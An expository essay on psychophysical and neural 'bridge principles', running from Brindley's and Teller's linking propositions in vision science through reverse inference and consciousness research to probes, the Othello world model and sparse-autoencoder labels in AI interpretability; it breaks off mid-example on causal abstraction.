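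In 1960 the British physiologist Giles Brindley argued that any inference from sensations to nerve signals needs an explicit bridging statement, which he called a psychophysical linking hypothesis. The only general hypothesis he trusted was that if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, a person cannot tell the resulting sensations apart. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) illustrates this with colour. The eye has three classes of cone, the cells that serve colour vision, and a cone signals only how much light it has absorbed. Two lights that all three classes absorb equally must therefore look the same, even if one is pure yellow and the other a mixture of red and green.

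The converse of the hypothesis is false, because two stimuli can look the same to a person and still affect her nervous system differently. For example, someone who has lost colour vision through damage to the cortex may see two lights as alike even though her cones respond to them differently. But the hypothesis does imply that if a person can tell two stimuli apart, they must have different effects on her brain, so researchers can look for the cells that respond differently.

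Brindley therefore preferred experiments that test only whether people can tell two stimuli apart, which he called Class A. His Class B covers questions about how things look. Morgan and colleagues cite a rough test from John Mollon, another vision scientist, that a task is Class A if you could train a pigeon to do it. All visual illusions are in Class B, for which no linking hypothesis is as clear as Brindley's.

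### Teller's five families

The American vision scientist Davida Teller took a more permissive approach in "Linking Propositions" (1984), which Noë and Thompson (2002), in *Vision and Mind*, reprint. She catalogued the links that her colleagues actually used and sorted them into five families. Four of these start from a proposition of the form

φ → ψ,

where φ is a feature of the neural state and ψ a feature of the sensation. The contrapositive, ¬ψ → ¬φ, follows by logic. The converse, ψ → φ, does not, yet vision scientists have relied on it heavily, because for a long time they knew much more about what people see than about what their neurons do.

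The basic proposition of the identity family is close to Brindley's. Its converse is that indistinguishable sensations come from identical neural states. The yellow light and its red-green match look the same, so the signals they produce must become the same somewhere in the visual system. This reasoning led to the correct idea that colour vision depends on only a few kinds of receptor. Teller knew of no case in which careful use of the converse had misled anyone.

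The similarity family covers sensations that are alike but not identical. The long-wavelength and short-wavelength ends of the spectrum both look reddish, so researchers assume the nervous system codes them in similar ways.

Mutual exclusivity concerns sensations that never occur together. People do not ordinarily see a reddish green, so vision scientists infer that the signals for red and green exclude each other at some stage, as they would if a single channel's activity rose for red and fell for green. In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported that some people do see a reddish green under highly unnatural conditions. Teller's more cautious version of the link allows for this, because the signals might exclude each other at an early stage but not at later ones, where an experimenter could in principle activate both.

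In the simplicity family, simple sensations correspond to simple neural signals. For example, one particular yellow looks neither reddish nor greenish, and the usual explanation is that the red-green channel is at its neutral point when we see it. Teller thought this family was weak because scientists disagree about what counts as simple.

In Teller's fifth family, analogy, a neural process is taken to explain a perception because graphs of the neural and perceptual data look alike. In dim light, people's sensitivity to different wavelengths closely follows the absorption curve of rhodopsin, the pigment in the eye's rods, and much other evidence supports the explanation. There is less evidence for the textbook account of Mach bands, the illusory bright and dark stripes that people see at the edges of a gradual change in brightness. Some researchers have recorded peaks and dips in the firing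 of cells in cats' retinas at roughly the positions where the stripes would appear. But the retina is far from wherever perception arises, and Teller pointed out that the explanation needs a "nothing mucks it up" proviso, meaning that every later stage must preserve the pattern.

Teller complained that vision scientists often relied on such links without stating them. For example, they think it needs explaining why the visual scene looks continuous when its left and right halves go to separate hemispheres of the brain, but few think the same about why the world looks upright when the image on the retina is upside down. In each case they are assuming, usually without saying so, an answer to whether the arrangement of signals in the brain has to match what people see. She suggested that researchers state their linking propositions in a paragraph or two of their papers, so that others could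 check them for consistency and try to refute them.

### A cell that fires for Jennifer Aniston

One unstated link that Teller criticised is that a neuron's role is to signal whatever makes it fire fastest. Textbooks call some cells in the visual cortex "line detectors" because a line at a certain angle excites them most. But nobody calls a cone that is most sensitive to light of 570 nanometres a "570-nanometre detector". A brighter light of another wavelength can produce the same response, so the cone's response alone doesn't identify the wavelength. Peter Lennie and Anthony Movshon found the same ambiguity in the visual cortex of cats, where striped patterns that differed in angle, spacing and contrast could produce identical responses in a cell.

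In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported unusually selective cells in the human brain, which researchers now call concept cells. Surgeons had placed electrodes deep in the temporal lobes of eight patients with epilepsy to find where their seizures began. The researchers showed each patient about 90 pictures, noted which ones made a cell respond, and then tested different pictures of the same person or thing. One cell in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, fired for seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for 80 other pictures. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name.

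The "only if" is doubtful in the bridge principle that the first cell fires if and only if the patient recognises Jennifer Aniston, because the patient saw so few pictures. The same cell was later found to respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. In a follow-up study in 2006, the group estimated that a cell of this kind responds to about half a per cent of the things a person can recognise, or roughly 50 to 150 things for someone who recognises between 10,000 and 30,000.

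The recordings also do not show what the cell does for the patient. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides can usually still recognise celebrities they knew before the loss, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggested that the cells have more to do with memory than with recognition. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate several claims that researchers conflate when they say a neuron "represents" something: that its activity carries information, that the information is relevant to the animal's goals, that it is in a form other parts of the brain could readily use, and that they do use it. A rat's brain could carry detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls without using it to search for food. Recording from a cell can establish that it carries information about Jennifer Aniston, but only an intervention can show directly that the rest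 of the brain uses that information.

### Changing a monkey's mind about motion

The same gap exists in simpler kinds of perception. Many cells in the visual cortex respond to differences between the images in the two eyes, which people use to judge depth. DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998) noted in *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth* that these cells do not necessarily contribute to seeing depth, since some may have other roles.

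William Newsome's group had already tested such a link for motion. They studied the middle temporal area (MT) of monkeys, where most cells respond best to motion in a particular direction, which tends to be similar for neighbouring cells. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report that monkeys judged motion less well after chemical damage to MT, that single cells were sensitive enough to account for the animals' performance, and that stimulating the cells changed the animals' judgements.

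The third result came from Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*. A monkey watched a patch of flickering dots for one second. Some of the dots moved together in one direction while the rest moved at random. The monkey then reported the direction by looking towards one of two lights. The experimenters placed a fine electrode among cells that shared a preferred direction, say upwards. They showed the dots in the part of the scene to which those cells responded, and made the dots that moved together go either upwards or downwards. On half the trials, chosen at random, they passed a tiny current through the electrode while the dots were moving. The monkey earned its reward for reporting the dots' actual direction, so it gained nothing by following the current.

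With the current on, the monkeys reported motion in the cells' preferred direction more often. *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992) reported 139 follow-up experiments. The current had a statistically significant effect in 89 of them, and in 86 of those it shifted judgements towards the preferred direction. The size of the shift varied between sites, but it was often equivalent to making an extra 10 per cent or so of all the dots move in that direction. This was a substantial effect in a task designed to be near the limit of what the monkeys could see.

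This supports a causal bridge, but it is less clear what psychological change the neural activity caused. The monkey may have seen more upward motion, or it may only have become more inclined to answer "up". Morgan and colleagues show how hard it is to tell these apart from answers alone. They asked people whether the middle of three blobs was above or below the line between the other two, and on some runs told them to answer "up" whenever they were unsure. This instruction shifted people's answers as an illusion would, without making them less precise.

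Trials with current were mixed at random with the others, and the direction of the shift depended on which cells the electrode had reached, so a fixed habit of guessing cannot explain the monkeys' choices. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) also found that stimulation sped up decisions for the preferred direction and slowed decisions for the opposite direction, as one would expect if the current added to the evidence from the dots.

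However, Hanks (2006) reports that stimulating the lateral intraparietal area also changed monkeys' choices and how long they took. Cells there seem to accumulate evidence towards a decision, so stimulation could change a monkey's choice without changing what it sees. The safest reading of the MT experiments is that the monkey's brain treats activity in MT cells as evidence of motion in their preferred direction, which is still much more than anyone has shown for the Jennifer Aniston cell.

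### Reverse inference and Bayes' rule

Most research on human thought uses brain scanners, which measure changes in blood flow rather than the firing of single cells. In a typical study, volunteers do a task that involves a mental process such as reading, and the researchers see which regions become more active. Many researchers then reason backwards, concluding from activity in a region that a particular process must have been going on. The psychologist Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference, and in 2006 he worked out how much support it provides for the conclusion in a well-known case.

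Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, has been associated with language since the nineteenth century. Let *L* mean that a task involves language and *A* that Broca's area is active. By Bayes' rule,

P(*L* | *A*) = P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) / [P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) + P(*A* | ¬*L*) P(¬*L*)].

Poldrack took the probabilities from a database of published imaging results. Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language, or 19 per cent, and in 199 of 2,353 that did not, or 8.5 per cent. If a researcher starts out thinking that language is as likely as not, the rule gives

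P(*L* | *A*) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69.

Seeing the area active therefore raises the probability of language processing from 50 to 69 per cent, so the activity is only weak evidence of language processing. The result also depends on the starting probability. Only 27 per cent of the comparisons in the database involved language, and a researcher who starts from that figure ends up at 45 per cent, which means the task is still more likely than not to have involved no language.

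The inference is weak because knowing that language activates Broca's area does not tell us what else activates it. Suppose a region were active in every language task and also in 80 per cent of other tasks. If the probability that a task involved language were initially 50 per cent, seeing the region active would raise it only to about 56 per cent. Teller's propositions likewise do not imply their converses.

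In 2011 Martin Lindstrom, a marketing consultant, wrote in the *New York Times* that people literally love their iPhones. His evidence was that the sound of one ringing activated the insula, a region he associated with love. Poldrack and other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies. If it is active in exactly a third, Bayes' rule implies that its activity can at most triple the probability of love, even if love activates it every time. A 1 in 100 chance that someone loves her phone would rise to at most 3 in 100.

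Poldrack's figures are rough because the database classed tasks very broadly and people doing a "non-language" task may talk silently to themselves. Researchers can find stronger bridge principles by looking for more selective regions or for patterns across many regions. But the strength of a principle still depends on how often the same activity occurs without the mental process, which researchers can learn only by studying tasks that don't involve that process.

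### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists can rarely check their conclusions against a complete account of how the brain works. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by applying neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and games consoles, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

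In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the rest stopped only one or two games, and in some cases the only game affected was Donkey Kong. By the usual reasoning of damage studies, the transistors in those cases are "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose switching varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them has the function of signaling brightness.

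The label "Donkey Kong transistor" is a bad bridge, even though the finding behind it is correct and comes from an intervention. A transistor is a switch that works with others to carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the chip can no longer perform. Donkey Kong presumably used some operation during start-up that the other two games did not. If Jonas and Kording had tested a fourth game that used the same operation, it would have failed too, and the transistor would no longer have seemed specific to Donkey Kong. Because the label reflects the choice of three games more than anything in the chip, it leads to wrong predictions about untested games, which a label such as "part of the adder" would avoid.

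Brains differ from chips in ways that limit the comparison. A brain often keeps working after losing a few cells, whereas a single broken transistor can stop a chip, and neuroscientists can usually study more than three behaviours. But these differences don't justify inferring a part's function from the one task that fails without it. If damage to a brain region impairs reading and spares two other tasks, researchers still need to find out which step in reading has gone wrong, and whether tasks they have not tested also use that step.

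John Krakauer and colleagues argued more generally, in "Neuroscience Needs Behavior" (2017), that researchers should carefully analyse a behaviour and break it down into component processes before looking for the neurons responsible. Experiments on neurons can show that a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, but not what the behaviour consists of. One of their examples is the slow movement of people with Parkinson's disease. In behavioural experiments, patients could move at normal speed with normal accuracy, which suggests that they do not usually move slowly to stay accurate. They needed more attempts to do so, however, as if they were reluctant to spend the effort. A neuroscientist who knows this will look for cells that affect how much effort a movement seems worth, as well as cells that control its accuracy.

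Colour vision supports the case made by Krakauer and colleagues, because experiments on matching lights pointed to three kinds of receptor long before anyone could identify the cones. But findings about the brain have sometimes changed the psychology. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953, he learned to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and improved from day to day without remembering that he had practised. Cases like his led psychologists to divide memory into kinds they had not clearly separated before. Psychologists needed a behavioural test to reveal the division, which fits what Krakauer and colleagues say about understanding, but nobody would have thought to run it on him without the damage. Analysing behaviour before looking for its neural basis seems right as a default, provided researchers are willing to revise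 the analysis afterwards.

### Bridging principles before the experiment

Careful analysis of behaviour helps less with conscious experience, because nobody can observe another person's experience directly. This is a problem for the search for the neural correlate of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with being conscious of something. Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, imagines a "consciousness meter" that a researcher could wave at a subject while recording from the brain. No such device exists, so the researcher needs a principle for deciding when the subject is conscious, and she has to adopt it before she can learn anything from the experiment.

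The most common principle is that people are conscious of what they say they are conscious of. Hardly anyone requires an actual report, so researchers extend it to whatever a person could report. Monkeys cannot report anything in words, but Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained them to press levers to show which of two competing images they saw. Chalmers thinks such studies rely on a broader principle, that information is conscious when it is directly available to control many kinds of behaviour. He calls this global availability and reconstructs the search as an argument:

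1. Consciousness ↔ global availability (the bridging principle).
2. Global availability ↔ neural process N (the experimental finding).
3. Therefore, consciousness ↔ neural process N.

The experiment supports only the second line. Chalmers grants that researchers do not test the first, and says it rests on judgements about what counts as conscious and on what each researcher knows from her own experience. He concludes that researchers who find N cannot use it to test for consciousness in systems where it no longer has the same role. In the 1990s, for example, some researchers linked consciousness to cells firing in rhythm about 40 times a second. Chalmers says that producing this rhythm in a test tube would almost certainly not produce consciousness, because the rhythm mattered only for its part in making information available.

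One objection is that the conclusion remains untested if nobody can test the first line. This matters most when theories disagree about the first line. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes having an experience from being able to use it in reasoning, speech and action. If people sometimes have experiences they cannot report, an experiment that uses reports to decide when they are conscious will count those experiences as absent. Chalmers also remarks that the method almost forces researchers towards Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, which explains consciousness by a system that makes information available throughout the brain. If he is right, the theory's success in such experiments is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

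Some evidence does bear on the principles. The first people to use thermometers had no independent way to measure temperature either, but they could check whether different instruments agreed. Consciousness researchers can likewise check whether words, lever presses and other responses agree. These responses disagree in blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex correctly guess the position of objects that they say they cannot see. To handle such cases, Chalmers requires that the information be directly available, and perhaps available for voluntary control.

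This refines the principle, but it trusts what the patients say over what their guesses show. If reports miss some experiences altogether, researchers can't discover this by comparing measures they have checked against reports. Physicists eventually found a way to measure the speed of atoms without a thermometer, but neuroscientists have no comparable way to measure experience without relying on reports. Chalmers allows one possible exception, in which a researcher tests a principle on herself, but everyone else would have to learn the result from her report.

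## How do researchers tie a pattern inside a neural network to a human concept?

AI researchers can record far more of a neural network than neuroscientists can of a brain, but they still have to find out which patterns of activation correspond to which human concepts. In the most common method, a researcher picks a concept, collects inputs, labels each one according to whether the concept applies, and trains a probe to predict the labels from the activations.

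### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, computes

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the vector of activations, *w* is a vector with one weight for each activation, and *b* is a single number. The expression *w*·*h* is the score of *h* along the direction *w*. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns any number *z* into a value between 0 and 1, which the researcher treats as the probability that the concept applies.

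Suppose a layer has only two units, the concept is "written in French", and training the probe has produced *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. A sentence with activations (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.82. A sentence with activations (0.5, 1) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which gives 0.27. The probability is one half along the line 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ = 1, so the probe classifies sentences on one side of the line as French and those on the other as not French. The vector *w* is perpendicular to this line, and researchers associate its direction with the concept.

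To find *w* and *b*, the researcher starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce a penalty, which is −ln *p* for a French sentence and −ln(1 − *p*) for any other. If the first sentence above is French and the second is English, the penalties are 0.20 and 0.31. She then tests the probe on sentences she did not use in training. If it classifies them well, she has a candidate bridge principle: a sentence is in French if and only if the activations it produces lie on one particular side of the line.

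### Has the network learned the concept, or has the probe?

A probe might predict a concept accurately because the network has already computed it, or because the probe has learned to compute it from other information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb, for example. Nothing in English would lead a network to learn these tags, so a probe can predict them correctly only by memorising which tag goes with which word.

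Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and they called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its selectivity. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that had one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

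The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe also reached 96.3 per cent on a version of the model whose upper layers had random weights and so had learned nothing about context. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can usually predict its tag.

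Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are too unlike language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked like the least selective of several when judged by control tasks, but the most selective by another measure. Control tasks assume that the activations contain nothing relevant to the random tags. But the tags depend only on the word, and activations usually contain information about which word the network is processing, so a high score on the control task may be partly due to the network.

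It seems best to choose a control that matches the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an internal state, copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run, will lead to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well using only a state's position in the reasoning. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls, so they were detecting more than position.

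Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls this a general problem for probing, because a probe detects what activity correlates with, not what it does in the rest of the system. Recordings from the Jennifer Aniston cell had the same limitation. AI researchers can overcome it more easily because they can set any activation to any value and observe the effect.

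### A network trained only on moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. The players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, and a single move can change many of those colours.

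Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data was 20 million games, each a list of randomly chosen legal moves such as E3 or D6. The researchers did not give it the rules or a picture of the board, and its 60 possible inputs (one for each square where a player can place a disc) began as arbitrary symbols. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. The researchers also trained a network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary games, which can begin with C5, was still only 0.02 per cent, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

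Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, but on about a quarter of squares when applied to the random network. This suggests that the low error rate was due to the network's training and not merely to the power of the probe. The researchers concluded that the network encoded the board, but not in a simple linear form.

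To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed it. They gave the network part of a game and adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, say from white to black. They did this at the fourth layer and every later one, because later layers would otherwise have drawn on information about the original board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the ten moves the network rated most probable and counted how many were wrongly included or left out. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors relative to the altered board without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

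The researchers repeated the test with boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and which therefore could not have appeared in training. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Crude damage to the activations might have made the predictions worse, but it would probably not have produced the correct list of legal moves for a particular impossible board.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

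The linear probes failed because of the labels the researchers had chosen for the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. At the best layer, the probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Linear probes trained with the labels "black", "white" and "empty" had never exceeded about 75 per cent.

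Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are both +1 or both −1, and white otherwise. A linear probe that has access to both numbers computes *w*₁*m* + *w*₂*t* + *b* and classes the disc as black if the result is positive. For the two black cases to come out right, both of these must be positive:

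*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b*.

Adding them gives 2*b*, so *b* must be positive. In the two white cases these must both be negative:

*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b*.

They also add up to 2*b*, so *b* must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, even though the two numbers together determine the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can, because it can in effect multiply *m* by *t*.

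This also fits the 75 per cent figure. A linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones, and about 53 per cent of the squares in the test games were empty. A probe that did this perfectly but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

Nanda and colleagues used the new directions to alter the board much more simply. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly lower than with the earlier method. They also removed discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

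The board does not explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves could often be read off at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have simpler rules for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing the board still changed the predicted moves in these positions, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) re-examines the question with several other language models and new kinds of probe. In philosophy, *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues from the original experiment's test with the missing opening that the network cannot be a look-up table, which can only return answers already put into it.

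The two descriptions of the board are equally accurate, both use everyday words, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. But a bridge to "mine" and "yours" needs only one direction per label, while a bridge to "black" and "white" is more complicated because it must also include whose turn it is. If nobody had tried "mine" and "yours", researchers might still think that the network has no simple encoding of the board. Nanda and colleagues give this as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A failed probe is evidence only about the concept it was trained on, and a probe for a closely related concept may succeed.

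### Sparse autoencoders

Othello has only a few sensible descriptions to try. Nobody can list in advance all the concepts that a large language model might encode, so many researchers start from the activations instead and look for a concept afterwards. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

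*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are grids of weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector *f* usually has many more components than *h*, and these components are the features. *ĥ* is an attempt to rebuild *h* from them. In the basic version, training reduces the sum

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

where the first term penalises poor rebuilding and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Each column of *W*₂ is a direction in the original layer, which the autoencoder adds in proportion to how active the feature is.

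A layer may have more features than units. For example, two units can carry three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The activations (−1.2, −1.6) are twice the third direction, so an autoencoder that has found the three directions can describe the change in both units with one active feature. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

The autoencoder numbers its features but doesn't name them. To name feature 512, a researcher collects passages that make it active and looks for what they have in common. Since an autoencoder can have many thousands of features, researchers now usually give this job to a language model. In *C²R* (2026), for instance, one model described a feature after seeing 15 samples of text, and another used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on 15 new samples. The label is scored on how good those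 predictions are. The second model's answers matched those of human judges 97.3 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that it can stand in for people in this test, but not that the labels are good.

### How far can anyone trust the labels?

A label's score depends heavily on which passages researchers use to test it. Suppose a feature responds to contracts and its label is "legal language". The label will score very well if the passages that don't activate the feature come from recipes and sports reports, but much worse if they come from court rulings. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that accounts for this by using both randomly chosen passages and passages that leave the feature inactive but activate another feature with a similar direction. Two language models each write labels and test the other's.

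Even a good score can mislead if the feature is rare. Suppose researchers test a label on 50 passages that activate a feature and 50 that don't, and the judge is right about 45 of each, or 90 per cent. If the feature is active in only one in a thousand passages of ordinary text, then among 100,000 passages the judge would correctly pick out 90 of the 100 that activate it and wrongly pick out 9,990 others. Fewer than 1 per cent of the passages judged to fit the label would activate the feature. Poldrack made the same point with his calculation about Broca's area.

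Labels can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing examples of the concept. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but is inactive in arbitrary cases because another feature is active instead. For example, a feature might respond to every mention of an animal except elephants, which have their own feature. Testing features one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, since each looks coherent alone. In the terms used for reduction, the label is a one-way bridge. If the feature is active, the text is about an animal, but a researcher using the feature to find every mention of animals would miss the elephants.

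The language models that write the labels also make mistakes that are hard to spot by reading. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) fed feature directions back into the language model they came from and asked it to describe them. It described one feature as "a small hill or mound of earth", which scored 0 per cent. After the researchers trained a small adapter to convert the direction into a form the model could handle, it produced "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", which scored 100 per cent. Both descriptions are fluent. The researchers recommend checking such labels by generation scoring, in which a model writes new text to fit the label, and the feature should become active on that text if the label is right.

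Other work casts doubt on automated label scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in these scores to choices about how to run the process. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies structural shortcuts in the data used for scoring, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder can work well even if its features are not reproducible. A label with a high score is therefore a reasonable guess about a feature, but researchers should test it in other ways before relying on it.

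### Is "the sarcasm feature" a finding?

A bridge principle must not be true by definition. Suppose a researcher calls feature 512 the sarcasm feature. If by "sarcasm" she means whatever activates feature 512, she has stipulated a name, which may be convenient but can't be wrong and adds nothing to our knowledge of sarcasm. If she means sarcasm in the ordinary sense, she has proposed a hypothesis, which other people can test by collecting remarks, having readers judge which are sarcastic, and only then checking when the feature activates. The concept and the feature each need an independent criterion, just as temperature and molecular energy do.

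A researcher can turn a hypothesis into a stipulation without meaning to. She might label feature 512 "sarcasm" after noticing that it is active on several sarcastic film reviews. Later she finds that it is also active on some sincere complaints, and decides that these are "sarcastic in tone". If she stretches the word to cover every unexpected example, the label will always fit. She could instead change the label to "hostile or mocking remarks", which is a good hypothesis as long as she tests it on text she didn't use to form it.

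*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an independent criterion for networks that process images. The researchers matched features to concepts that people had already marked in photographs. They then made pairs of artificial images that differed in exactly one attribute, to check whether changing that attribute changed the matching feature. Autoencoders of moderate size did best on this test, and those with very large numbers of features sometimes did worse, which researchers could not have learned by judging whether the labels sounded plausible.

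### Harding's conditions for a representation

Suppose that readers' judgements do agree with feature 512. The network might still make no use of the feature, and many researchers would hesitate to say that it represents sarcasm. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property, and offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition:

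- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

A successful probe establishes the first. For the second, Harding proposes reducing the information about the property, leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the system does its task worse. But nobody knows how the later layers extract the information, so nobody knows exactly what to remove. Harding suggests using probes as stand-ins for the later layers and removing whatever any plausible probe could detect. She suggests counting a probe as plausible only if it is linear and no larger than necessary, though she regards the choice as an open problem. A probe much more powerful than the layers it stands in for may detect information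 that they could never use.

The third criterion is that activations can be wrong, which is needed to explain failures. Harding imagines a language model that judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation would be that the model wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. Information alone gives no basis for calling activations wrong. Baker and colleagues show this with the example of someone wearing glasses that swap left and right. Her brain carries as much information about where things are as it did before, but she reaches the wrong way.

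The Othello network does well on all three. The probes show that its activations carry information about the board, and the interventions show that it uses this information to choose moves. After an intervention, the network treats a white disc as black and predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game, which fits Harding's description of an incorrect representation.

*Representation in large language models* accepts much of this but raises two objections. First, it argues that a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets between any two places in the city, whereas Harding defines representation relative to a single task. This is a fair complaint about her definition, although any experiment has to use particular tasks. Second, it argues that misrepresentation is not needed as a criterion, because errors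 need not cause failure. For example, a map that is right about the highways but wrong about the side streets will serve a driver who never leaves the highways. But Harding says only that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse, and this map meets her criterion because it requires that error be possible, not that it be harmful.

Another reason to keep the criterion is that it allows for misrepresentation. Feature 512 can misrepresent a remark only if something other than the feature determines whether the remark is sarcastic, and a label that is true by stipulation rules this out. When the feature is active on a sincere remark, a researcher has to decide whether the network made a mistake or she chose the wrong label. She can check how the network replies. If it replies as though the speaker meant the opposite of what he said, it probably mistook the remark for sarcasm. If it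 takes the remark at face value, the label is more likely to be wrong.

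## When is a mapping between a network and a concept too easy to mean anything?

The Othello interventions changed one square at a time, but researchers often want to link a network to a whole procedure, such as checking whether two shapes match, checking whether two faces match, and comparing the answers. Causal abstraction, a framework that the computer scientist Atticus Geiger and others adapted to neural networks, gives the most exact form of this link. A researcher writes the procedure as a simple model whose variables people can understand. An alignment map assigns the network's internal states to those variables, and the match has to hold under interventions.

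### Copying a sum from one run to another

Suppose the simple model adds three numbers by computing *S* = *x* + *y* and then outputting *S* + *z*. For the input (1, 2, 3), *S* is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), *S* is 9 and the output is 15. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on one input, the base, but sets a variable to the value it has for another input, the source. If (1, 2, 3) is the base, (4, 5, 6) is the source and *S* is the variable, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

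A network that adds in the same two steps should also output 12 when the researcher copies whatever corresponds to *S*. Imagine a layer of two units with the activations

*p* = 2*x* + 2*y* − *z* and *q* = 2*z* − *x* − *y*,

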